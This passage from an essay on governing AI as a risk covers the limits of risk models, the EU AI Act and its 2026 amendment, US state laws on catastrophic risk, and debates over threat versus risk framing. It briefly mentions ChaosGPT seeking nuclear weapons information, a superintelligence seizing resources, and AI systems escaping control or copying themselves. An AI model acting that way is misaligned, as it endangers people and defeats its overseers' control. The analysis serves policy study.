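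Most current risk models assume that the steps in a chain are independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 1,000. But if the same skill determines all three, an attacker who can manage one step can manage the others, and the chance may be as high as 1 in 10. The assumption of independence alone can therefore make an estimate too low by a factor of 100, an error as large as the one at the imaginary laboratory. Correcting it is difficult because the number of pairs of inputs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten.

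Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that many may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. A developer has good reason to act if the estimated risk from known scenarios exceeds a threshold, but a system below the threshold may still be too dangerous because of scenarios missing from the calculation. The estimate is a lower bound only if analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included.

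The hardest problem is checking the results. Insurers can compare their flood estimates with later floods, but analysts of AI catastrophes are trying to prevent the events that would test their predictions. They can still test some of the steps. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure whether beginners with access to an AI system do better on a hacking task than beginners without it. This could improve the 30% estimate in the hospital table, but not the estimate of how many criminals will try.

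### Harms that nobody listed

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that better risk models would not solve the underlying problem, because AI harm often emerges from interactions between AI systems, companies, users and regulators, and nobody can find it by examining each of them separately. A system that looks harmless by itself may become dangerous as part of a longer chain of decisions. Rules also change behaviour. If a rule covers only certain kinds of system, a company may divide or relabel its product to escape it, and the harm may move to where nobody is measuring it.

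On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Testing each program separately might not have revealed a fault in any of them.

The same crash suggests that Paz's conclusion is too strong. American regulators responded with automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices move too quickly. A pause can limit a crash even if nobody predicted its cause. Paz's objection applies best to methods that need a complete list of scenarios, and risk logic in Corry's sense does not need one. For example, thinning a dry forest gives some protection whatever starts the fire. Paz recommends using simulations to explore how people might react to new rules, but anyone who builds a simulation also has to decide which people and reactions to include.

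Jackson and colleagues concede much of the objection. They describe the range of possible AI failures as open-ended, and note that most current risk models cover a single point in time and leave out how attackers and defenders adapt. They propose using several risk models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Analysts would record the evidence for each assumption and revise the assumption when something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Paz wants similar monitoring and continual revision, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than about how far to trust the resulting numbers.

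They also argue that rankings of safeguards may be more reliable than estimates of total damage. Suppose one risk model puts the yearly damage from hospital attacks at €40 million and another puts it at €400 million. If both show that better detection prevents more damage than stricter checks on who can use the AI system, hospitals and developers know which to try first, even if they don't know which total is right.

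This is a good defence of using risk models to choose between safeguards, but a much weaker defence of risk thresholds, because applying a threshold requires the total. If the limit is €50 million, a release would be allowed under one of these two models but not the other.

### What the numbers are good for

A ranking can also mislead if it omits dangers that would affect only some of the options. Analysts can compare two ways of protecting hospitals fairly well even if they have overlooked some kinds of attack, as long as those attacks would get past both. Comparisons between using and not using geoengineering are less reliable, because overlooked dangers such as a research race would arise mainly from developing it. The same problem affects decisions about whether to release an AI system.

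Numbers are more dependable for exposing assumptions. The 0.75% in the geoengineering example rests on invented figures, but readers can now ask anyone who favours the programme why it would collapse less often than that. Analysts can also expose some assumptions without numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts less emphasis on quantities and uses flowcharts to trace how particular AI capabilities could lead to harm. A flowchart can reveal a missing safeguard, but not whether it would be worth adding.

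Numbers can give experts more authority than their knowledge justifies. Andersson, Hansson and Fridahl note in *Expertise at the Limits of Quantified Risk* that public trust in environmental experts has long rested on their ability to quantify risk. Geoengineering modellers cannot do this reliably, because a full test of the technology would require deploying it. Andersson and colleagues argue that these modellers instead ask people to trust their ability to turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns" by identifying gaps in knowledge that nobody had noticed. This claim is more honest than a precise probability would be, but it still leaves the modellers with considerable influence over which gaps receive attention.

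AI developers are more tempted to present an estimate as a measurement because they profit from releasing their systems. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. Publishing every detail could help attackers, so the evaluators might need confidential access. In the hospital example, they would need to see the 30% figure as well as the €44.8 million, and have the standing to argue that the 30% figure should be 35%.

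## What follows when AI is regulated as a risk?

Lawmakers have started to regulate AI as a risk without waiting for reliable estimates of the harm it could do. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines risk much as engineers and insurers do, by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. But the Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for, so nobody has to calculate that risk to learn which rules apply. For example, software that ranks job applicants is classified as high-risk even if it rarely makes mistakes.

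The European Commission, which proposed the law, presents the categories as a pyramid with the fewest systems at the top.

| Level of risk | Example | What the Act does | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Scoring people on their social behaviour and penalizing them in unrelated matters | Bans it | February 2025 |
| **High** | Ranking job applicants | Requires risk management, testing, records and human oversight | December 2027 |
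| **Limited** | A customer service chatbot | Requires the company to tell people that they are talking to a machine | August 2026 |
| **Minimal** | A spam filter | Adds no specific duties | None |

A company that sells hiring software will have to identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how likely they are, and reduce them. It must consider both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, as Fry explains in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025). It must also monitor the software after selling it, and repeat the assessment if the software changes substantially. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the company checks its own compliance.

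These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment that postponed them. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies need were late, and so were the national bodies that will check compliance.

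The amendment also changed what some of the categories cover. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product can count as high-risk, and the EU narrowed the definition of "safety function". In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from crushing people still qualifies, but software that only shortens waiting times does not. The EU also added to the prohibited category AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

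### Rules for the most capable models

Sorting AI by its use works badly for a model that people can use to write both job advertisements and malicious code. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these rules have applied since August 2025. The strictest ones concern "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

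The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Regulators can check this figure fairly easily, but it measures the size of the training run, which is only a rough indicator of the danger.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Lingevičius notes that about 1,000 stakeholders took part in developing it. The Code asks providers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework and apply it to each model. They have to consider at least four dangers:

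- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each danger, the provider works out how the harm could occur, tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add safeguards or hold the model back. Providers must also protect the model from theft, report on it to the Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test it. The Code does not set a level of acceptable risk. Each provider must set and justify its own criteria, so choosing a risk threshold remains difficult.

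Three American states have passed narrower laws for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

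Under this definition, a chatbot whose bad medical advice seriously injured 1,000 people one at a time would not pose a catastrophic risk. Software that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not pose one either. California's legislators chose to protect lives and property from sudden disasters, while the EU also set out to protect rights.

Some duties in these laws govern what Corry calls the conditions of possibility for harm, and others apply only after an incident. Even if nothing goes wrong, large developers in California must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, report on each new model when they release it, and protect employees who warn of danger. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

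New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028, which are another way to govern conditions. The EU's Code also combines both kinds of duty. Its deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

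Reporting an incident can also help prevent the next one, if officials use one company's accident to warn the others. But the laws give developers an incentive to make vague promises rather than precise ones. A California developer, for example, writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following what it wrote. Auditors will find it easier to catch a developer breaking a promise than to object that the promise was too weak.

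The fines also differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

### Corry's model applied to the EU

Lingevičius used Corry's model to study how the EU arrived at its policy. The dissertation covers 75 documents that EU institutions issued between 2018 and 2024, along with 11 interviews with officials and advisers. Lingevičius sorted 658 passages that mention risk under Corry's three elements and a fourth, the EU's dealings with the rest of the world.

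Lingevičius found two **referent objects**: fundamental rights and the democratic political system. Policymakers promised safety for both. They took the term "safety" from product law, where it mostly means that a toy or a machine meets a standard. The **conditions of possibility for harm** included intrusion into private life and discrimination, which people already experience, and a future in which AI acts without human control. The **governance programme** consists of principles about keeping humans in charge, the AI Act itself, risk assessments, and new institutions such as the AI Office.

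These findings fit Corry's model in most respects. Officials told Lingevičius that the matter was urgent, and one said "something needs to be done". Yet the EU responded with ordinary legislation, and the main high-risk rules will take effect almost ten years after the Commission's first AI strategy of April 2018.

The model fits less well on who has to change. Corry expects a governance programme to change the thing it protects, as when a town in a forest replaces its wooden roofs. The EU wants to protect rights and democracy, but most of its rules apply to companies that make or use AI. This looks more like controlling a source of danger than making society less vulnerable to it. The closest the rules came to reducing that vulnerability was a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 amendment reduced this to a duty to take measures to support their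 staff's learning.

The top of the pyramid also contains some threat logic. The Commission describes an unacceptable risk as "a clear threat" to people's safety, livelihoods and rights, and the Act eliminates such systems by banning them. But a ban that a parliament passes under its usual procedure is not an exceptional measure. The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, where claims of an urgent threat are most likely.

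Lingevičius selected passages because they mention risk, so the study was bound to find risk throughout the policy, and it is hard to tell how common risk logic was. Passages about jobs, investment or competition with China that never mentioned risk would have shown how much of the policy was normal politics. The study is therefore better evidence of what EU officials meant by risk than of how much it mattered to them.

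#### Agentic security

Lingevičius argues that the EU's main worry was the loss of human agency, meaning people's capacity to stay in control and make their own decisions. Lingevičius calls this concern **agentic security**. It differs from national security, which concerns threats to a territory, and from most work on human security, which deals with harms such as hunger and violence. EU documents treat AI as something alien that must remain subordinate to people. The European Parliament called for "stop buttons", and the Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interrupt it.

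The idea explains why hiring software and autonomous weapons appear in the same policy debate. In both cases, people fear that a machine will make a decision that a person should make. But a person who is kept in the process may still have little control over the decision. A recruiter who has to approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. The recruiter could press the stop button at any time, but would rarely have enough information to know when to press it.

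A focus on agentic security can also hide the harm people do to each other. Lingevičius points out that bias and discrimination have human and political origins, and that the EU has funded AI for border control that critics consider intrusive. A border guard who uses software to watch migrants is fully in control of it, so human control alone would not protect the migrants' rights.

#### Technocratization

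Lingevičius's other main argument is that the EU responded through **technocratization**. Officials reused standard tools from other policies, presented expert knowledge as neutral, and left contested decisions to administrators and companies. This is a more specific version of researchers' criticism that climate adaptation has been depoliticized.

The best evidence concerns the pyramid of risk categories. Parts of the EU described the categories as objective or based on evidence, but a Commission official told Lingevičius, "This is not a scientific exercise. It is a political exercise". Another interviewee recalled heavy lobbying over which uses belonged in which category. A German government commission had already proposed a five-level pyramid, and an adviser said the European Commission used the German work as its main starting point. The EU's four levels may be as sensible as the German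 five, but no experiment could determine which number is right.

However, elected politicians debated and voted on these categories in public. The charge of technocracy is stronger against the technical standards that came afterwards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to protect fundamental rights, but leaves much of the detail to standards written by private bodies. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warned while the law was still a draft that this would let private bodies make contested political decisions. Engineers can standardize how to record a test result much more easily than what makes a hiring decision fair.

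Kaminski also drew on the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of a "science charade", in which experts make political choices and present them as technical ones. One predictable result is delay, because the experts keep looking for a technical answer that does not exist. The EU's standards were late, and it postponed its rules for hiring software by 16 months. This is consistent with Wagner's argument, though standards for a new technology might have been late anyway. The Parliament and the member states had to decide what to do about the delay, which brought the matter back into politics.

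### The case for treating AI as a risk

Supporters of risk regulation say it puts effort where the danger is greatest. Fry cites an Australian government paper that contrasts AI for sorting parcels with AI for deciding who gets a job or a school place. If officials applied the same rules to both, they would waste time on parcels or check the hiring software too lightly. Fry correctly notes that industry promotes this argument, but an argument that benefits companies can still be correct.

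Risk rules can also adapt. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) object to the popular idea of putting guardrails around AI because guardrails are fixed, whereas AI changes quickly and people use it in very different ways. They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law makes a company plan for dangers and keep watching for them without prescribing the design of its product. They compare this to a leash because the technology can go to new places while someone remains responsible for it.

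Another advantage is that officials and auditors can inspect the plans before anyone gets hurt. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski accepts that risk regulation seems to suit AI in many ways, because lawsuits often work badly. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, and would struggle to prove bias without seeing how it treated thousands of others. An inspector with access to the company's records could find a pattern of bias that a single applicant would miss.

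The value of inspection depends on what the law allows people to see. Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation that all use the word "risk" but have different purposes. The last column of the table applies them to hiring software.

| Model | Where it developed | Hiring software under this model |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantitative assessment** | US federal agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s | An agency estimates wrongful rejections and compares their cost with the cost of preventing them |
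| **Democratic oversight** | US environmental law | The company publishes an assessment, and the public comments before anyone uses the software |
| **Allocation of enforcement by risk** | British regulation, after an official review in 2005 | A regulator puts hiring software in a high category and inspects it more often |
| **Enterprise risk management** | Companies' internal practice | The company looks for problems throughout the product's life and reports them to its own managers |

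Kaminski traces the AI Act mainly to the third model and the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk to the fourth. The new state laws combine the fourth model with part of the second, since developers manage their own risks but must publish how they do it. Developers do not have to wait for public comment before releasing a model.

The models can conflict. Employees may write more frankly about a product's faults if only their managers will read the report, but outsiders then have to trust the company. Publishing the report would help outsiders check it but might make it less honest. Independent audits are a possible compromise, because an auditor can read the frank version and tell the public whether the company is doing its job.

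Supporters therefore cannot claim that every risk law has all the advantages. The high-risk rules are adaptable partly because companies do much of the work themselves, which leaves the public with less to inspect. Kaminski doubts that companies will truly reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside accountability.

The categories are not always proportionate. Kaminski warned that sharp boundaries between them would create cliff effects, in which similar systems face very different rules. For example, the Act lists software that prices health insurance as high-risk, but not software that prices car insurance. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without another full law, so it can correct such gaps if it notices them and companies do not persuade it not to.

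### Does risk regulation assume that people will use the technology?

Kaminski's central criticism is that risk regulation usually assumes people will use a technology despite its harms. Regulators then ask how to fix it, and may never ask whether anyone should use it. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word "techno-correctionist" for this habit. For example, a company might spend years making its hiring software less biased against older applicants while nobody discusses whether a machine should rank people for jobs.

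The obvious reply is that the Act also bans some uses of AI. Employers may not use it to infer their workers' emotions, however accurate the software is, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. The EU can add to the list, as it did in 2026 with the ban on sexual images.

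However, that new ban is partly risk management. It covers AI systems intended to produce the forbidden images, and a company cannot make those systems lawful by improving them. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union lets a company make such a generator lawful by adding safeguards that prevent this outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This seems sensible for a tool with many harmless uses, but it is techno-correctionist in Kaminski's sense.

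Kaminski is thus right about most of the pyramid but wrong about the very top. The criticism would be more serious if high-risk assessments never led anyone to abandon a system. After December 2027, researchers could follow 1,000 planned uses of AI and count how many were dropped because of an assessment's findings. If none were, the assessments would look like a formality. Even 20 would show that assessments sometimes lead organizations to refuse the technology, although researchers would also need to know how many of the other 980 should have been dropped too.

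### Harms that are hard to measure

Fry and Kaminski both argue that risk regulation gives more weight to harms that are easy to measure, such as car crashes, than to harms such as a loss of dignity. Fry gives the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned pictures of Black women. Each search does little visible damage, but the results repeat a prejudice that can affect someone's career. Fry thinks harms like this get too little attention because the people who define the categories seldom suffer them.

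The AI Act does not list image search as high-risk, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large search engines and online platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights. The hairstyle example is therefore better evidence that the AI Act is incomplete than that EU risk law cannot address such harms. It is still unclear how a search company should measure prejudice, or how much would be unacceptable.

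Measurement can also disadvantage minorities when the harm is easy to count. Suppose hiring software assesses 10,000 qualified applicants, 200 of whom are deaf, and wrongly rejects 2% of the hearing applicants and 6% of the deaf ones.

9,800 × 0.02 = 196 hearing applicants

200 × 0.06 = 12 deaf applicants

The software wrongly rejects 208 people, or about 2.1% of applicants. If the company had set a limit of 2.5%, the software would pass, even though it is three times as likely to wrongly reject a deaf applicant as a hearing one. A company that wanted only to reduce the total number of wrongful rejections would have little reason to help deaf applicants first. Lowering their error rate to match that of hearing applicants would prevent 8 wrongful rejections, while lowering the rate for hearing applicants from 2% to 1.5% would prevent 49.

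The remedy is to set a limit for each group as well as for the total, much as Dutch law sets a minimum level of flood protection for each person behind a dike. The company then needs to know which applicants are deaf, but European privacy law restricts the use of health data. The 2026 amendment allows more companies to use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Measurement helps the minority here, because nobody could find the problem without it.

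Fry also objects that some dangers are too uncertain to count as risks, an argument that recalls Frank Knight's definition. Fry's example is ChaosGPT, an autonomous program that a developer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It searched for information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but did no serious damage. Fry thinks such cases point to "unknown unknowns", harms that nobody has imagined and whose probability nobody can calculate.

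ChaosGPT is a poor example of this, because people had imagined a program trying to destroy humanity long before anyone built one. They lacked a good estimate of how likely such a program was to succeed. Aven's wider definition of risk covers that kind of ignorance, and the EU's Code calls for providers to look for dangers beyond the four it names. Fry's objection works better against the Act's definition, which combines probability and severity as if both could always be estimated.

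Fry also shows that a shared definition does not guarantee shared judgements. Researchers found that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain scored the risk of food businesses very differently under the same EU rules. The AI Act relies on authorities in 27 countries, which will have to judge fairness and dignity.

### Can a right be an acceptable risk?

The Act allows a company to sell a high-risk system if the risk that remains after its precautions is "judged to be acceptable". This is a normal standard for a lift, since no lift is perfectly safe, but applying it to fundamental rights is open to the objection that the law then treats violations as tolerable losses. A deaf applicant's right not to suffer discrimination does not depend on how many other people the software treats fairly.

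The strongest reply is that the Act adds to existing rights without replacing them. An EU directive from 2000 already forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as disability, religion and age. If the hiring software passes every test and an employer uses it to discriminate against one deaf applicant, that person can still sue. This is because acceptable risk under the Act determines only whether the company may sell the software.

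The final Act also contains protections missing from the draft Kaminski studied. Before using a high-risk system, some organizations must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed, how a person will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. People can demand an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them, which would help the deaf applicant find out what happened.

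These protections have large gaps. The duty to assess rights applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A supermarket that uses AI to hire cashiers does not have to do this assessment. An organization also does not need the consent of the people affected, and an official who finds a serious danger to their rights may still decide that the benefits justify the danger.

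Legislators make such trade-offs too, as they did with facial recognition. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, but makes exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Amnesty International, which Lingevičius cites, accused the EU of putting industry and law enforcement before human rights. Risk logic did not create this conflict, since courts were weighing privacy against public safety long before AI risk assessments existed, but it can make the choice between them look like a calculation.

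Kaminski's complaint about compensation is harder to answer. Risk regulation tries to prevent harm and usually offers little to people it fails to protect. Lawsuits can compensate them, and regulators also learn something from each case about what went wrong. Without lawsuits, regulators may depend more on what companies tell them. Kaminski therefore suggests keeping risk regulation and considering individual rights and liability as additions to it. Fry similarly wants regulators to learn from their results and to make more use of outside groups.

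Europe has followed this advice only in part. A revised product liability directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim compensation when defective software injures someone or damages their property, but it does not cover discrimination. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people prove other claims of harm from AI, so the deaf applicant will still depend mainly on a directive from 2000.

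## Should catastrophic harm from AI be treated as a threat or as a risk?

The European Union and several American states regulate catastrophic harm from AI as a risk, through ordinary laws about tests, reports and fines. Some scholars consider this far too mild for a danger that might end human life, and want governments to treat the danger as an existential threat. Others defend risk management within ordinary policy as the approach most likely to last. A third group thinks that predictions of catastrophe already give too much influence to the people who make them, and that governments should bargain openly over AI as they do over taxes or housing.

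Suppose a company trains a model that can explain how to build a new virus. Under threat logic, a government might seize the model immediately. Under risk logic, the government would already have required the company to test the model, add safeguards and protect it from theft. Under normal politics, legislators would weigh the danger against the model's possible medical benefits.

### The case for "existential security"

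Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, made the case for threat language in a 2020 essay on "existential security". Hobson and Corry (2023) explain in *Existential security* that Sears thought the means of destruction had outgrown the institutions that protect people. National security protects states, and human security protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence, but neither puts the survival of the species first. Sears therefore attempted macrosecuritization, keeping the Copenhagen School's formula of existential threat and exceptional measures but making humanity the referent object.

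Extinction differs from a flood because nobody rebuilds afterwards. A city can live with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding every year for centuries. If humanity faced a 1 in 100 chance of extinction every year, its chance of surviving a century would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. No constant yearly risk of extinction is tolerable for ever, which is a reason for an all-out effort to end the danger instead of managing it. A defender of risk management could reply that ordinary regulation can also reduce a risk year after year, as it has with airliner crashes. But investigators made flying safer largely by studying crashes, and no one would be alive to study an extinction.

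Sears later concluded, in a 2023 dissertation, that past attempts to securitize dangers to humanity failed mainly because rival great powers put their own security first (summarized in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For example, in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later.

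Buzan and Wæver suggested a reason for this in 2009. A state can strengthen its people's sense of belonging together by defining itself against a rival, but humanity as a whole has no rival. If they are right, someone who warns that AI endangers humanity may persuade a government that the danger is grave without persuading it to consider more than its own country. The government might then try to build the most powerful AI before other countries do.

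### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's attempt to think carefully about security, but they doubt that the language of state security can be safely applied to the whole human species. Humanity has no parliament or spokesperson, so someone has to speak in its name. People who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have often excluded others, including those whom colonial powers called savages. Treating everyone as one endangered species can also hide that some people create far more of the danger than others, or suffer far more from it.

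Suppose a world body proposed to halt the training of powerful AI for twenty years. A country with plenty of doctors might give up little, while a country with very few might lose a cheap source of medical advice. Both want to avoid extinction, but they could reasonably disagree about how much to sacrifice to make it slightly less likely. Someone who announces that humanity needs a halt is deciding that question for them, and so is a company that announces that humanity needs faster progress.

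The question of who can declare an emergency makes this harder. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. No world government exists to make that decision for humanity, so the most powerful states would probably make it. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would be carried out by "a global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states.

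Their other main objection is that emergency powers used to prevent an existential catastrophe may have no natural limit. Securitization theory assumed a fairly direct threat, such as an invading army, but researchers who study existential risk often worry about circumstances that could one day make a catastrophe possible. Those circumstances include the presence of laboratories, computers and scientific knowledge, which are everywhere.

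Hobson and Corry's example is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or do both good and harm, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If people could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials, for example, deterring governments would not be enough. Bostrom argued that surviving such an invention might require constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government.

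Suppose, for example, that a world police force monitored 8 billion people to find 1,000 who were planning a catastrophic attack, and its software classified 99.9% of people correctly.

1,000 × 0.999 = 999 plotters found

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = about 8,000,000 innocent people flagged

The police would flag about 8,000 innocent people for every plotter. Everyone flagged could see a lawyer and challenge the evidence under ordinary law, but might not be able to under exceptional measures.

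Bostrom was more cautious than Hobson and Corry suggest. His case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he acknowledges that governments could abuse such a system. The objection also doesn't rule out all threat language. A government could use emergency powers to shut down one AI system that was already copying itself between computers, without watching the whole population.

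Hobson and Corry's warning complicates Corry's 2012 model, which separated risk politics from exceptional measures. They now accept that people can combine the two, as Clapton found with the American travel ban, but they consider this dangerous. Corry's distinction is therefore more useful as advice than as a description, since governments may be able to keep emergency powers for direct dangers and ordinary law for background conditions, but won't necessarily do so.

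### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The choice between threat and risk also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In a **decisive** catastrophe, a single abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, that pursues a harmless-sounding goal by taking control of the world's resources. In an **accumulative** catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

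Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. People no longer trust what they read because convincing fakes are everywhere. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has destroyed many jobs, and household devices give hackers a way into important networks. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

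Separate regulators could easily miss such a danger. Suppose a country can recover from a crisis as long as at least one of five systems keeps working, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing. If AI doubles each chance to 20%, the probability that all five fail changes as follows:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

Each regulator would see one risk double, while the risk of losing everything would rise 32-fold. Kasirzadeh also expects failures to spread from one system to another, which would increase the danger further.

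Kasirzadeh recommends centralized control for decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons, and a network of information-sharing bodies for accumulative risks. These two approaches correspond only partly to threat logic and risk logic, respectively.

Risk logic suits accumulative catastrophe. There is no enemy to defeat and no obvious day on which to declare an emergency, so governments have to strengthen the background conditions. Emergency measures could make matters worse by adding surveillance and restricting rights, which Kasirzadeh counts among the harms that accumulate.

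Threat logic suits decisive catastrophe less well than it seems to, because governments cannot attack a dangerous AI system before it exists. Until then, they can use licences and inspections to deal with the conditions that could lead to one, such as large stocks of chips, poorly protected laboratories and companies that fear falling behind. Control of nuclear materials already works largely this way. International inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites for decades under agreements that states signed.

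Emergency powers would matter more once an AI system was escaping control. Fire law makes a similar division between inspectors, who follow a routine, and firefighters, who may break down a door without asking. Both act under existing laws. A government could likewise decide in advance who may shut down an AI system, on what evidence and for how long. By the strict definition, such powers might not be exceptional, because the officials would still be following the rules.

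Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment and provides little evidence of how likely either catastrophe is. One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted it. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they can become permanent.

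### Risk management within ordinary policy

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments should move away from threat language about AI, towards risk management and eventually ordinary policy. They think rivals are more likely to cooperate on a shared risk than on a threat for which each blames the other. They also argue that many useful rules don't require an emergency. Aircraft and medicine companies already have to give regulators their test results, so AI companies could do the same.

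Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every advanced system. That seems doubtful, since airliners and new medicines already need official approval under ordinary law. If AI could be controlled in the same way, risk management could go further without threat language than they expect.

They based their argument partly on a study of 25 "speech acts" in the United States, which were documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labeled passages in these texts with 30 codes and counted how often each code appeared. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 passages. "Risk" had 1,135, about three times as many as "threat", which had 383. The table shows how often "risk" and "threat" each appeared together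 with other codes.

| Paired with | Risk | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | 145 | 90 |
| **Control** | 106 | 14 |
| **Regulation** | 66 | 7 |
| **Militarization** | 27 | 11 |

The raw figures can mislead because "risk" was so much more common. In proportion to its total, "threat" appeared with "security" almost twice as often:

Risk: 145 ÷ 1,135 ≈ 13%

Threat: 90 ÷ 383 ≈ 23%

By the same calculation, "regulation" appeared in 6% of the passages on risk and 2% of those on threats. This fits the idea that "risk" and "threat" belong to different ways of governing. The figures for "militarization" fit it less well, because that word appeared in about 2% of the passages on risk and 3% of those on threats.

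Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a sharper contrast between government bodies. In President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of the codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. They counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They suggest that an institution's structure and mandate shape how it talks about AI. Because most of the threat-based texts dated from Donald Trump's first term, they also considered whether the difference came from the president's politics, but they had too few documents to tell.

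The documents' different subjects may explain much of the contrast. Congress asked the commission to study AI and national security, whereas Biden's order mainly concerned safety and civilian uses. The order left most military and intelligence questions to a separate memorandum, which Biden signed a year later. To test the influence of institutions, researchers would need to compare what several agencies wrote about the same question at about the same time.

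A collection this small and hand-picked can show that American institutions use both threat and risk language, and can suggest reasons for the difference, but it cannot show how common either language is. Long reports also count for much more than short statements, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report whether a second reader would have chosen the same codes.

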